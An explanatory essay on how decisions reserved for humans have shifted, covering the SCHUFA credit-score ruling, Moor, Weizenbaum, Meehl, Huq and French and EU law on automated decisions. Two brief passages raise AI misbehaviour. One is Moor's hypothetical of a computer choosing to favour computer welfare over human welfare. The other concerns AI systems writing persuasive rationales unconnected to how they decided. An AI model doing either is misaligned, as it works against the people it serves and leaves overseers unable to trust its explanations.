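# How lists of decisions reserved for humans have shifted over fifty years

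## What it means to reserve a decision for people

Since the 1970s, philosophers, computer scientists, legislators and professional bodies have argued that people should keep certain decisions for themselves, however good computers become at making them. A reserved decision is one that a person must make under some law, professional rule, institutional policy or moral argument. Candidates have included prison sentences, medical diagnoses, refusals of credit and the choice of military targets. The boundary is the line, at a given time and place, between what a machine may decide and what a person must decide. It can be hard to locate, because a rule may name a person as the decider even when a machine's output determines the outcome in nearly every case.

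A German dispute over a loan illustrates the problem. A bank refused credit to a woman the judges call OQ after receiving unfavourable information about her from SCHUFA, a private company that scores how likely people are to repay. According to *Introductory Note to Case C-634/21* (Noguera, 2024), a bank employee made the final decision. When OQ asked SCHUFA what data it held on her, the company told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its clients made the actual decisions.

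If deciding means giving the final yes or no, the bank employee refused OQ's loan. Yet the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which heard her case, had found that a low score led banks to refuse "in almost all cases". In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision wherever banks give the score a "determining role" (*The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) opposes two data processing practices*, 2023). It left the German court to check whether national law contained a valid exception. One reason for the ruling was that if only the bank had decided, SCHUFA would have owed OQ no explanation of the logic behind the score, and the bank lacked the information to give her one.

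The answer therefore depended on how banks behave, as a 2023 commentary on Verfassungsblog, a constitutional law blog, pointed out. Some privacy lawyers dispute the facts. IAPP's *Key takeaways from the CJEU's recent automated decision-making rulings* objects that credit agencies' contracts typically tell lenders not to rely on the score alone. But such a contract term is part of the formal rule, meaning the written text on who decides. The Wiesbaden court's finding was about who or what decides most cases in practice.

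### Four strengths of reservation

Reservations vary in strength, and a useful way to compare them is by what happens if no person acts. A single law can contain several reservations. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024) covers people who find work through digital platforms, such as couriers and drivers, and member states must write it into national law by 2 December 2026.

The strictest form is a ban on machine use. The directive forbids platforms to use automated systems to process data on a worker's emotional state, or to predict whether workers will exercise rights such as collective bargaining. The machine may not even advise. (Nobody has to make these predictions by hand either, so a ban can abolish a judgement altogether instead of handing it to a person.)

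Giving a human the final say is a looser way to reserve a decision. The machine may collect evidence, rank the options and recommend one as decision support, but its proposal takes effect only if a person accepts it. Under the directive, any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account "shall be taken by a human being". The bank employee in OQ's case also had the final say, at least formally.

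With human review on request, the machine's decision takes effect at once and stands unless the affected person objects. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, takes this approach to some of the "solely automated" decisions it permits, roughly those with serious effects that no person was meaningfully involved in making. If such a decision is lawful because of a contract or the person's consent, that person has the right to obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the outcome. The affected person has to ask for the review, but may not know that a machine made the decision.

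The last kind of reservation is a power to override. Here too the machine's decision stands by default, but the person who can stop it works for the organisation that runs the machine. The directive requires platforms to employ enough overseers with the competence, training and authority to overrule automated decisions, and it protects them from dismissal for doing their job. An overseer who expects punishment for overruling the system has good reason to leave it alone. An override is weaker than review on request in some settings, but an attentive overseer with time to act may catch errors that no affected person would have reported.

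The phrase "human in the loop" blurs these differences. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, define it as an individual involved in one particular algorithmic decision, and warn that this definition misleads. They note that a count of more than forty US government policies requiring human oversight or involvement combines people who take part in each decision with people who only supervise the process. They also point out that law can keep a person in place without explicitly requiring one. A liability rule may make a human signature the safer choice for an institution, or the riskier one.

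### Selecting, weighing and having authority

In *Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?* (1979), the philosopher James Moor distinguished between a narrow and a broad sense of making a decision, which helps clarify what a reservation protects. In the narrow sense, to decide is to select a course of action, as someone does when picking a card in a card trick. In the broad sense, it is to investigate what could be done, evaluate the alternatives, and choose based on that evaluation.

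Moor was answering critics who granted only that a computer could decide in the way a tossed coin does. His counterexample was Arthur Samuel's checkers program, which looked a few moves ahead and scored each resulting position with a formula based on features of the board. By playing many games, sometimes against itself, the program learned how much weight to give each feature, and it eventually beat a human champion. Moor considered this deciding in the broad sense. He did not think the program needed to be conscious of what it was doing, since drivers in heavy traffic make complicated decisions while thinking about something else.

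In OQ's case, the employee made the selection, but SCHUFA's formula had already done much of the weighing. A rule that guarantees a human final say ensures that a person makes the selection, but it may leave almost all of the weighing to the machine.

Two recent surveys show that this arrangement has become common and acceptable. *Atria Dawn* (2026) asked people doing AI-assisted projects who had proposed each option and who had selected it. For choices of method, the most common pattern was that AI proposed and a human selected (55.4% of decisions). Humans made the final choice in 85.5% of method decisions and AI in 9.2%. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) analysed 2,156 written answers about everyday and work tasks, and found that respondents rarely wanted a task done entirely by humans or entirely by AI. Many wanted the AI to do most of a task and leave the approval to them; one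 would let it find appointment times but not confirm any. The 85.5% figure measures who made the final choice, not how carefully they examined the options or what the AI had left off the list.

Moor also distinguished the ability to decide from the power to decide, which means being in the right position and having the authority. Many people may be able to make a US president's decisions, but only one person at a time has the power to make them, and that power comes from an election. Moor used this example against the claim that computers never decide because people merely use them to decide. He argued that voters also use a president to make decisions, and the president is still a decision maker.

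A rule that reserves a decision for people withholds from machines the authority to make it. Whether machines have the ability to make it is a separate question, which can be tested. People may defend the rule by pointing to what machines cannot do, but that argument weakens as machines improve. They may also give reasons that would hold even if machines were perfect, as Moor did for the one kind of decision he would always keep from computers, the choice of basic goals and values. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar distinction, treating the handover of AI research to AI agents as complete only when the agents have "both the capability and the authority" to run it without people.

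### Four causes and the order of events

Four causes might explain why a boundary moves. Capability means that the machine has come to match or beat people at the task. Liability concerns who must answer or pay when a decision proves wrong, which is a problem when a machine decides because, as Moor put it, "One cannot sue a computer." Cost is the money, time or staff that an institution saves by letting the machine decide. Drift is a change in who decides in practice that nobody chose as policy or recorded in a rule.

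Since several of these are usually present at once, it helps to establish when machines in any given field first matched people, when someone accepted liability for the machines' errors, when machine decisions became much cheaper than human ones, when practice changed, and when the formal rule changed.

If decisions came off the reserved list because machines became good enough at making them, people should have kept making those decisions while machines were worse at them and handed them over soon after tests showed that machines did as well. A delay of decades would be evidence that capability did not trigger the change, though it might still have been necessary for it.

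If liability is the reason a decision stays with people, the record would look different. An accurate, inexpensive machine would go unused, or only give advice, until a manufacturer took responsibility for its mistakes or a legislature assigned that responsibility. Practice would then change within a few years. Liability can also return a decision to people, when an institution has to pay for a machine's error and puts a person back in charge.

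If cost caused the change, it should follow a widening gap in price between human and machine decisions, whether from cheaper computing, a surge in cases or a shortage of staff. It could happen before the machine is as good as a person. Moor warned that economic incentives could stop people from asking how competent the computer was.

Drift is the hardest to date because nobody announces it. Practice changes while the rule stays the same or changes only years later. A loan officer might at first disagree with an automated score one time in five, then one time in fifty, then never. No manager ordered this, and the officer still signs every letter. One possible cause is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without checking it enough.

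This test is better at ruling out causes than at proving one. Institutions act on what they expect as well as on what has happened, and a liability premium is also a cost. It is also hard to date when machines "matched people", because the answer depends on the task, which people are compared, and how performance is scored. Psychologists have argued about these questions since before there were computers.

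### Formulas and experts before the boundary moved

In 1928 the sociologist Ernest Burgess published a study of 3,000 prisoners paroled in Illinois. He took 21 facts about each, such as the type of crime and the number of earlier offences, and counted how many favoured success. Prison psychiatrists made their own forecasts, and *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* reproduces the comparison for two of them. Their forecasts of success were right 85% and 80% of the time, against 76% for the count, and their forecasts of failure were right 30% and 51% of the time, against 69%. The psychiatrists also set aside an unknown number of cases as doubtful, while everyone got a forecast from the count.

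Another early study compared two ways of predicting the grades of 162 first-year students at the University of Minnesota. A clerk put two numbers, school rank and an aptitude score, into an equation. Counsellors, most of them with doctorates, based their predictions on the same two numbers as well as further tests, a personal questionnaire and an interview. The equation's predictions correlated with men's actual grades at 0.45 and the counsellors' at 0.35. For women the two correlations were practically equal, at 0.70 and 0.69.

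The psychologist Paul Meehl gathered such comparisons in his 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*. "Clinical" there means a judgement that an expert forms in the head, and "statistical" means a fixed rule based on past frequencies. He had between 16 and 20 studies, depending on which ones counted, and in all but one the formula did about as well as the expert or better. Meehl cautioned that nearly all the studies dealt with predicting success in training, return to crime or recovery from psychosis, and that he knew little about how skilled the clinicians were. Grove and Meehl later reclassified the one exception as a tie because its statistics had been inflated (*Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, 1996).

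*Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000), a meta-analysis that pooled 136 earlier studies, found that mechanical methods were about 10% more accurate than clinicians on average. Depending on the analysis, the mechanical method was substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies and the clinician in 6% to 16%. In many of the rest they were about equal. The mechanical advantage held even against experienced clinicians, and clinicians did relatively worse when the data included clinical interviews. Grove and Meehl report that in most of the studies the clinicians had all the information the mechanical method had, and more.

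*The robust beauty of improper linear models in decision making*, published 25 years after Meehl's book, presented evidence that even a simple formula that gave every factor equal weight beat clinical intuition at predicting one number from others.

Recht (2025), in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, argues that the terms of Meehl's comparison almost guarantee that crude statistical rules do well. The comparison requires a short list of possible outcomes, machine-readable data, and a score averaged over many cases. Suppose 20 of 100 borrowers with identical recorded data will default. If *p* is the forecast probability of default, *q* is the share who do default, and each forecast is penalised by the square of its error, the average penalty is *q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*², which is smallest when *p* equals *q*. Forecasting 20% for everyone gives an average penalty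 of 0.16, compared with 0.17 for a forecast of 10% and 0.25 for a forecast of 50%. A forecaster who has only these data can do no better than give the group's default rate, and past records usually supply a fair estimate of it.

An expert can outdo a statistical prediction by noticing something the data omit. Meehl's example was a professor who goes to the cinema on 90% of Fridays but has just broken a leg. He accepted that clinicians spot such exceptions, but replied that one can also tally how often they are right when they claim to have spotted one.

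Recht accepts the arithmetic but questions how widely it applies. Formulas become less accurate as populations change. A doctor or a judge may be weighing benefits that the score leaves out, and the person concerned cares more about their own case than about the average. Meehl himself thought clinical expertise was indispensable for open-ended questions. The studies show that simple rules could match experts at a particular kind of forecast, but not that a rule could do all the work of a parole board or a psychiatrist. Nor does a forecast of default by itself settle how much risk a lender should accept.

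Even for the forecasts, practice hardly changed. Formulas were generally cheaper than professionals' judgement and at least as accurate, yet Grove and Meehl observed in 1996, after 66 years of such findings, that most professionals still relied on their own. Ten years earlier, Meehl had explained this reliance by saying that some colleagues had never heard of the research, while others feared for their jobs or self-image, or felt that using an equation treats a person as an object. He had little patience with that last feeling, and thought it unethical to charge a patient or the taxpayer ten times as much for a less accurate prediction.

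## The arguments of the 1970s for keeping decisions from computers

In 1976 Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, defended the unease about formulas that Meehl had dismissed. He had written a simple program called ELIZA that imitated a therapist's half of a conversation, and was alarmed that people responded to it as if it understood them. In his book *Computer Power and Human Reason*, he argued that people should not give computers certain tasks, even ones at which the machines might succeed. Moor's 1979 paper was partly a reply. In 1978 France passed a law against some automated judgements of people. By 1979, if a much-shared photograph is genuine, IBM was teaching its staff that computers must not make management decisions because nobody can hold them accountable.

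### Weizenbaum on alien intelligence

Weizenbaum saw no way to put a bound on the intelligence a computer could in principle attain. He quoted his own statement of this view in *A Response to John McCarthy* (Weizenbaum, 1976), where he complained that McCarthy, a leading artificial intelligence researcher at Stanford, had misread him as arguing that computers were too stupid to judge people.

Weizenbaum argued that a computer learns from experience that must differ from a person's, so its intelligence, however great, stays alien to some human affairs, including judging and psychiatry. A computer may still reach a correct decision in these areas, but only, in words that Moor quotes, "on bases no human being should be willing to accept", and so it ought not to have the task. Weizenbaum thought that computers were tossing coins in a more sophisticated way. A judge who tossed a coin would sometimes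 reach the right verdict, but the defendant would still have grounds for complaint.

In *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason*, the Stanford computer scientist Bruce Buchanan (1976) identified two premises in Weizenbaum's argument. The first is the moral premise that it is wrong to cause people to be treated as less than "whole persons". The second is that computers can never fully understand human problems, because they must ignore whatever parts of experience language cannot describe. Together, the premises would forbid giving a computer any task that requires understanding and empathy. Buchanan doubted that the moral premise was easy to apply, since people sometimes want to count as anonymous units, as they do when they vote. He also thought that the argument, taken to its extreme, would imply that the worst human decision maker is better than the best program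 anyone could ever write.

Weizenbaum conceded that some impersonal treatment was necessary. A surgeon could not cut into living flesh without some psychological distance from the patient, he admitted. He asked only that the surgeon keep a sense of the patient as a whole person somewhere in mind.

Moor disputed Weizenbaum's step from "alien" to "unacceptable". A foreign doctor may make better medical decisions for a remote tribe than anyone in it, and a computer that never has an infection may be very good at deciding how to treat one. Outsiders may lack information, but an informed outsider can still be competent. Moor also asked what Weizenbaum meant by "bases". If he meant the machine's internal workings, what matters is whether they reliably produce good decisions. If he meant the reasons the machine gives, a computer might conceivably give excellent ones, such as detailed precedents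 or a superb theory of justice. Weizenbaum had not shown that either kind of basis must always be unacceptable.

The geneticist Joshua Lederberg (1976) thought that most of the book's case against machine intelligence was repeated assertion of faith, but he found one argument persuasive. He wrote that compassion and judgement rest on knowledge of the world gained from a lifetime of being human and having "shared love". He thought it unlikely and undesirable that machines would ever get that experience.

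Human experience may matter because it supplies knowledge, such as what five years in prison does to a family. In that case a machine might get the knowledge some other way, and tests could show whether it had. Or experience may matter because only someone who could suffer a punishment is entitled to impose it. That claim would apply even to a machine that always chose the correct sentence, so testing the machine's decisions could not settle it. Weizenbaum needed the second claim, but most of what he wrote about learning and socialisation supports the first.

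### The quarrel over machine therapy

McCarthy saw no objection to therapy by computer if it cured people. The Computer History Museum's *The Promise of the Doctor Program* describes the psychiatrist Kenneth Colby's work at Stanford on automating therapy. Colby made the more modest argument that help from a machine was better than no help.

Weizenbaum replied to McCarthy in April 1976 that prefrontal lobotomy, an operation that cuts connections in the front of the brain, also "cures" certain mental disorders, but that one has to ask how it harms the patient and the surgeon. Many surgeons, he wrote, spend years seeing patients as objects to cut and sew, and end up seeing everyone that way, including themselves. He feared that patients treated by a computer would necessarily come to see themselves as objects too, and he believed that machine therapy would spread an image of what it means to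 be human that would be ruinous to the culture. He argued that a treatment that made patients see themselves as objects could not count as a cure in any sufficiently broad sense.

Weizenbaum's reply is stronger than McCarthy's question allowed for, because it names a harm that patients could suffer even if they recovered completely from their original symptoms. But he offered no evidence that the harm would occur. His surgeons were human, so the comparison shows at most that a narrow way of working can dehumanise, whether a person or a computer does the work. Researchers could also ask patients whether they come away thinking of themselves as objects. In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), the legal scholar Aziz Huq mentions a therapy chatbot called Woebot, then used by one to two million people, which users found easier to talk to because they did not feel judged. Their comfort does not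 prove that the program left their self-image intact, but it is hard to reconcile with the word "necessarily".

The alleged damage to culture is harder to check, since it could affect people who never used such a program. Lederberg was sceptical of the historical argument for it. He said the most savage tyrannies he could find, including Nazism, firmly believed in a special life force and thought their own people had more of it than others. They did not think of human beings as machines.

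None of this led the two sides to agree. In September, Weizenbaum reported that Lederberg had revised his review, partly in response to Weizenbaum's comments, but that McCarthy seemed unwilling to change a word.

The reviewers offered their own tests for when to trust a program. Buchanan wanted a manager who understands the basis of the program's decisions and remains able and willing to override them. Lederberg expected that some problems would need programs that grew beyond what their programmers had written out in detail, and that people might solve problems with them without understanding how. Such a program would be an experiment, "to be validated only by experience". The two tests conflict when a program works well for reasons nobody can follow.

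### Moor's evidence of competence

Moor thought that how well a computer makes a given kind of decision was an empirical question, to be settled mostly by experience. In 1979 he considered it still uncertain whether computers would ever match people at most kinds of decision. He was equally unconvinced by researchers who promised that computers soon would and by philosophers who had ruled it out.

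The evidence Moor asked for depends on whether the standards for a decision are clear or fuzzy. Under clear standards, anyone can sort the decisions into correct and incorrect. A bet on a horse wins or loses, and if a bettor routinely picks winners, it hardly matters whether they can explain how. Under fuzzy standards, at least some decisions can't be sorted this way. Nobody can count how many of a professor's grades were "correct", so a sceptic has to look at the justification for each. Burgess's parole forecasts fall under clear standards because a prisoner either violates parole or does not. Prison sentences fall largely under fuzzy standards, so Moor would have examined a machine's reasons for a sentence as one examines a judge's. MYCIN, a program that advised doctors on infections, could already give reasons for its recommendations.

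He also demanded evidence from people who trusted computers too readily. A company might announce that its computer had decided on a 20% layoff when the machine had only listed the fifth of the staff with the least seniority. He thought "the computer says so" should carry no weight until someone had rigorously tested the computer's competence at making that decision.

Judging a machine by its justifications works less well if it composes them after deciding. Good reasons in one case are evidence about the next only if they helped produce the decision. MYCIN's explanations came from the rules it had applied, but a system that writes persuasive rationales unconnected to its computation could pass Moor's inspection every time and still decide badly. People also rationalise, and Huq argues that human decisions may be roughly as opaque as those of machine learning, so the test is less reliable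 for people too. The problem matters more for machines as their writing improves, because readers can then infer less from their fluency about how they decided.

### Three maxims and an exception

Moor thought people might have grounds for keeping a decision from even a perfectly competent machine. He considered three general rules and rejected each.

One rule would bar computers from making any decision that people want to make themselves. It has some appeal, because life would be worse if a computer chose which shoe someone puts on first in the morning, even if it chose competently. But people might also want to make certain medical decisions that a computer makes far better. Moor thought that if leaving those decisions to the computer saved many lives, the moral case for doing so would outweigh the pleasure and freedom of choosing.

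Another argument was that computers should not make any decision that people make more competently. He objected that some work, such as certain factory jobs or long space flights, is so boring, time-consuming or dangerous that sparing people from it would be worth some loss of quality.

The rule Moor found most reasonable would forbid any computer decision that people cannot override, but he gave a counterexample from traffic. If human drivers killed tens of thousands of people, computers killed far fewer, and the accident rate soared whenever people overrode the computer, there would be a persuasive argument for removing the override. The example defeats even this weakest form of reserving decisions for humans, but only if the figures are as Moor supposed.

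Moor judged each counterexample by whether computer decisions would serve human goals better. This test cannot be used to choose the most basic goals, such as promoting life and happiness, reducing suffering or seeking truth, because by definition there are no deeper goals by which to judge a change. Since people want computers to work for human ends, he concluded, computers should never decide what those basic goals are or how they rank. Otherwise, a computer might decide to promote computer welfare at the expense of human welfare. He did not think this prohibition would limit computers much, because people rarely change their basic goals.

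Deborah Johnson, who works on computer ethics at the University of Virginia, doubts that anyone could obey the prohibition on letting computers choose values. In *Moor's 'Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?'* (*Minds and Machines*, 2025), she argues that values are intertwined with computer decision making, so people cannot keep computers from choosing them.

This could happen in bail decisions. A tool that predicts which defendants will offend again can be wrong about different groups at different rates, and Huq points out that the usual measures of false alarms cannot all be made equal across groups at once. Any working tool therefore favours one kind of fairness over another, and Moor's ban explicitly covered priorities among values as well as the values themselves.

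Moor could answer that if people choose the measure of fairness and write it into the tool, they have ranked the values and the machine only applies their ranking. This works when someone did make that choice. Samuel's checkers program could safely learn its own weights because they all served one goal, winning, which Samuel had fixed. Bail has no single agreed goal, and a tool that learns from past cases how to trade liberty against safety may end up with a ranking that no one considered. Moor's reason for the ban survives Johnson's objection, but the ban becomes much more demanding than Moor supposed, because people would have to find and settle the value choices inside thousands of routine decisions.

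### Who answers for a computer's decision

The photographed page that circulates as IBM's reads, in capitals, "A computer can never be held accountable", followed by the conclusion that a computer must therefore never make a management decision. Willison (2025), in *A computer can never be held accountable*, believes the image first appeared online in a February 2017 tweet. Someone had found the page among their father's work documents, and a flood destroyed the original in 2019. IBM's archivist searched the collection several times without finding it, though branch offices apparently often produced material that nobody archived. Bonderud (2025), in *AI decision-making*, an article on IBM's website, nevertheless attributes the line to an "IBM Training Manual, 1979". The page may well be genuine, but there is no evidence that it was ever company policy.

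The argument is missing the premise that whoever makes a management decision must also be the one who answers for it. Requiring only that somebody answer for every management decision is not enough, because a manager or a company can answer for what the software decides. Moor, writing in the year the page supposedly dates from, also held that computers cause outcomes without bearing legal or moral responsibility for them, but he took a more permissive view. He concluded that people have a continuing duty to ask how competent the machine is and why they should use it instead of a person.

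Accountability requires an identifiable person to answer for a decision, and there may be too many candidates. Bonderud describes a crash in April 2024 in which a Tesla in "full self-driving" mode killed a motorcyclist while its driver was looking at a phone. Police arrested the driver, but one could also blame Tesla, the engineers who released the code or the regulator that allowed the car on the road. Guy Pearce, a consultant quoted in the article, says that "shared accountability often leads to no accountability." In 1976, Buchanan asked a related question about how a program could tell a manager enough to accept responsibility for its output. A manager who signs without that information is formally accountable for a decision that someone or something else made.

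Others reject the page's opening claim. In *It's much easier to hold computers accountable*, the writer Andy Masley suggests that people who repeat it really mean that nobody can socially punish a computer. He argues that punishment is a clumsy way to improve behaviour, and that there are better ways to improve a computer's. A company can record everything a self-driving car does, take it off the road and rewrite its driving software, while it would be monstrous to do the equivalent to a human driver. The car also has its maker's name on its side, whereas many human drivers who hit an animal leave before anyone can read the number plate.

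Masley is right about correction, but only whoever controls the machine can make the corrections. SCHUFA could inspect every factor in OQ's credit score, but she could not. His argument depends on owners having reasons to find and fix mistakes. He expects bad publicity to provide those reasons, which is plausible when a car runs over a pet in San Francisco but less so for a score that nobody sees.

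Accountability can also mean giving a true account of why one acted. A commenter on Masley's essay observes that a driver's memory of an accident, though partly reconstructed, is at least based on thoughts the driver had, while an AI's explanation of a decision may have no connection to the computation that produced it. Better tools for inspecting machines could eventually resolve this objection.

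Better tools would not answer the objection that computers lack moral agency. In an earlier paper, *Computer systems*, Johnson finds that computers meet four of the five conditions in the traditional account of moral agency but lack mental states, and therefore any intention to act that arises from freedom. The University of Oxford's *Moral Responsibility and Decision-making Computers* argues that someone harmed by a moral agent can say that they have been wronged, and that a computer's decision is different in nature even when it is no worse. This difference may not matter much to a person refused a loan. Another commenter on Masley's essay thinks it matters only to those who value punishment for its own sake, and asks why revenge on an unconscious machine should count for more than saved lives. But people can demand an apology or an admission of fault without seeking revenge, and correcting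 the program gives them neither.

### Whether a person has a right to a human decision

Forty years after Moor, Huq asked whether any of these concerns could justify an individual legal right to have a human make or review a decision. He considered only state decisions that either a person or a prediction tool could make, such as those about bail and welfare, and concluded that none of the concerns could justify such a right.

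Huq argues that giving everyone a right to human review may create more errors than it removes, though the case of Catherine Taylor seems to demand such a right. Taylor, an Arkansas woman, was refused federal housing assistance because an automated background check had wrongly flagged her, and the error was discovered only when one conscientious person looked into it. Against this, Huq cites studies in which probation officers who overrode a risk score made the predictions less accurate. When the Supreme Court gave judges more discretion in 2005 by making the federal sentencing guidelines advisory, differences between judges' sentences grew sharply and in some places almost doubled.

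Huq argues that restricting review to people who lost would not solve this. Those who appeal are likely to be people with money and know-how, not necessarily those with a good case, and a reviewer cannot easily tell the honest from the dishonest. If the tool ignores a fact that matters, the better remedy is to add the fact for everybody. This is persuasive about the total number of errors, but less so about Taylor, who needed housing immediately and could not wait for a better database. Huq accepts the implication that an error alone does not show that the state has wronged her, just as criminal law knowingly tolerates some mistaken convictions.

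He dismisses the argument from dignity just as quickly, since a hurried official who ranks a welfare claimant in a few minutes, and perhaps dislikes her, may humiliate her more than a machine would. He also rejects the idea that the state owes everyone a reasoned decision from a person, because officials often act without giving reasons, and the people who design a tool build reasons into it beforehand.

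The argument Huq treats most carefully is that a machine judges people by group statistics. Suppose a laptop shows a blue screen nine-tenths of the time. Its owner, in another room, can reasonably believe that the screen is blue, while a friend walking past can see that it is. If the screen had been red, the friend would have known, but the owner would still have believed it was blue. Statistical evidence, like the owner's belief, would be the same either way. It may be good enough for a forecast, but if courts convicted people on it, staying innocent would make no difference to the verdict and the law would lose its power to deter. Huq regards lost deterrence as the state's problem, not the defendant's. That seems hasty, because a man convicted because most people like him are guilty has a grievance of his own. But his grievance would be just as great if a human judge had relied on the same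 statistics, so it supports a right to individual evidence rather than a right to a human decision.

Huq proposes replacing the right he rejects with a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision", which at a minimum does not rest on flawed training data and meets the industry's common standards. He would still keep machines from making decisions for which past data are inadequate or which have an ethical component. He calls these limits practical and bases them on what the technology of 2020 could do. Language models now write reasoned opinions on ethical questions, so a reservation based on such limits has to be argued again with each generation of machines. Moor's ban on machines choosing basic goals does not, because a more capable machine would still have no further standard by which to show that its goals were better than ours.

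If the background check had been right about Taylor, as a much better system nearly always would be, she would have had no mistake to correct, and accuracy would have been a reason to use the machine. But no machine could have answered to her for the decision. Greater accuracy does not change that, though a law naming someone who must answer could. One of Huq's concerns grows as machines improve. The state and large companies hold the data and the computing power, so they stand to gain most from better predictions, and their advantage over the people they make predictions about increases. Huq takes this seriously but doubts that a right exercised by scattered individuals, one case at a time, would do much to reduce that advantage.

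## How law came to forbid only "solely automated" decisions

More than forty years before Huq wrote, France adopted something close to the right he rejects. Its law of 6 January 1978 on computing, files and liberties begins with the principle that computing must serve every citizen and must not harm human identity, human rights, privacy or freedom. Article 2 restricts what courts, administrations and companies may use as grounds for a decision.

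### The word "sole" in the French law of 1978

The final bill, the Sénat's *Projet de loi relatif à l'informatique, aux fichiers et aux libertés* (1977), restricts the use of automated processing that defines someone's profile or personality in decisions that involve a judgement of human behaviour. Courts may not use such processing as a basis for these decisions ("pour fondement"), while administrations and private bodies may not use it as their sole basis ("pour seul fondement").

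A judge who adds six months to a sentence because a program classed the defendant as impulsive breaks the rule for courts, even if the judge also read the whole file. A housing office may count the same classification against an applicant as long as it has some other ground. The drafters put "seul" ("sole") in the next paragraph, so they presumably left it out of the rule for courts on purpose. This counts against a possible narrower reading, that the rule forbids only judgments that rest mainly on a profile.

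Suppose a bank's program scores a loan applicant on her payment history and habits, and she falls below the cutoff. If the program sends the refusal itself, the bank has broken the 1978 law. Article 2 has no exceptions, so the bank is in breach even if she agreed to automatic scoring or could appeal. If a clerk glances at the score and her file and then signs the same letter, the bank has probably complied, because the article sets no minimum for how much the clerk must read or how often clerks must disagree with the program.

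The courts' rule therefore limits the machine's influence, while the rule for everyone else only requires that the machine not act alone. A bank can meet that requirement by adding a person without reducing the machine's influence. The requirement can also gradually lose its effect without anyone breaking it.

Article 3 of the same law gave everyone a right to know and contest the information and reasoning used in automated processing when an institution used the results against them. This right applied even if the processing was not the sole basis for the decision. Under such a rule, OQ could have demanded SCHUFA's reasoning whether or not a bank employee had made the final decision. Later European law tied the right to an explanation much more closely to the absence of a human, so her case depended on who had made the decision.

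### Exceptions for contracts, consent and administration

In 1995, the EU's first data protection directive extended the French rule for administrations and companies to every member state. Article 15 gave people a right not to be subject to a decision with legal or other significant effects based solely on automated processing meant to evaluate, for example, their creditworthiness, reliability or performance at work. The article contained no stricter rule for courts.

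The directive also introduced exceptions. A national law could authorise automated decisions if it included safeguards. A company could automate a decision about a contract if the person had asked for the contract and got it, or if there were suitable safeguards, such as a chance for the person to give their point of view. The bank's program could now lawfully refuse the applicant by itself if the bank let her respond. The directive did not explicitly require a person to reconsider her case.

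France brought its law into line in 2004. The revised law kept the old wording of the ban on decisions made solely on the basis of an automated profile, but greatly narrowed its scope by declaring that certain decisions did not count as such. These included contract decisions where the person had been able to submit comments, and decisions that gave people what they had requested. If a bank's program refused an applicant and the bank then invited her comments, French law treated the refusal as not solely automated, even if nobody at the bank had looked at it.

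The GDPR replaced the directive in 2016 and has applied since May 2018. Its Article 22 covers any solely automated decision with legal or similarly significant effects, whether or not the processing evaluates someone's personality. *(Il)légalité de la prise de décision automatisée après SCHUFA* (De Cooman and Dejaer, 2024) sets out three exceptions under which such a decision is lawful: it is necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person has a right to human intervention. Tighter conditions apply to decisions that use sensitive data, such as data on health, ethnic origin or religion.

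The change was mixed for the loan applicant. The bank could now automate its decision with her consent, a ground the 1995 directive had not listed. If it relied on the contract instead, it had to show that automation was necessary. She also gained an express right to have a person step in.

The French government also wanted to let administrations make decisions by program alone, which French law had until then forbidden. The Senate's rapporteur on the bill, Joissains (2018), in *Amendement N° COM-60*, accepted that algorithms had benefits but worried about how officials would use them. A program might overlook circumstances that deserved attention but that it had not been programmed to consider. If a system learned its own criteria, nobody might know what they were. Officials could also make policy in code and avoid the procedure for making regulations. Her example was Admission post-bac,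 the national system for university applications, which had ranked school-leavers by criteria that had a fragile legal basis and appeared in no regulation or public document. She argued that an administration should not use the machine's reputation for infallibility to hide its own choices.

She proposed to allow automation only where a program strictly applied legal rules to facts that officials had established by other means. Parliament dropped that limit but kept her rule that no program may decide an administrative appeal by itself. The law of June 2018 lets administrations automate other individual decisions if they tell people they are doing so, can explain in detail how the program processed the case, and use no sensitive data. France's Constitutional Council added that an administration may not rely solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without the administration's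 control and approval.

Joissains also proposed rewording the courts' rule to forbid judgments based on "profiling". Her counterpart in the National Assembly, Forteza (2018), in *Amendement N° CL104*, objected to similar wording in the part of the bill on criminal justice. She argued that "profiling" was a narrower term than "automated processing", so banning it would protect people less. The older wording survived, and French courts still could not base a judgment of someone's behaviour on an automated assessment of their personality, although the rule for banks and administrations had acquired a series of exceptions over forty years.

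### SCHUFA and the signature at the end

The GDPR does not define "solely". In guidelines revised in 2018, Europe's data protection authorities said that an organisation cannot avoid Article 22 by faking human involvement. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider the relevant data. A clerk who signs whatever the program proposes does not meet that standard. But an applicant would find it hard to prove what the clerk did, and studies of human review show that even a conscientious reviewer may change little.

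In OQ's case the Court of Justice treated the score itself as the decision, so it did not have to assess the clerk's role. It read "decision" broadly enough to include the result of calculating someone's ability to pay. Nobody seriously disputed that the calculation was automated, and the banks' reliance on it made its effect on OQ significant. Article 22 therefore applies to an agency's score when a lender "draws strongly" on it.

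The ruling also bears on a dispute that De Cooman and Dejaer describe, over whether Article 22 gives people a right to object to solely automated decisions or forbids them outright. Under the first reading, an automated refusal stands until the applicant complains. The data protection authorities had preferred to read it as a prohibition, and the court agreed, so an organisation without a valid exception breaks the law even if no applicant complains.

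Suppose the bank in the example buys its score from an agency and follows it in 98 cases out of 100. Before the ruling, both companies could argue that Article 22 did not apply because a clerk signed the decision. Now the agency needs its own exception for the score. It usually has no contract with the applicant and has not asked for her consent, so it may have to rely on a national law that authorises scoring. This is why the Court of Justice told the German judges to examine German law.

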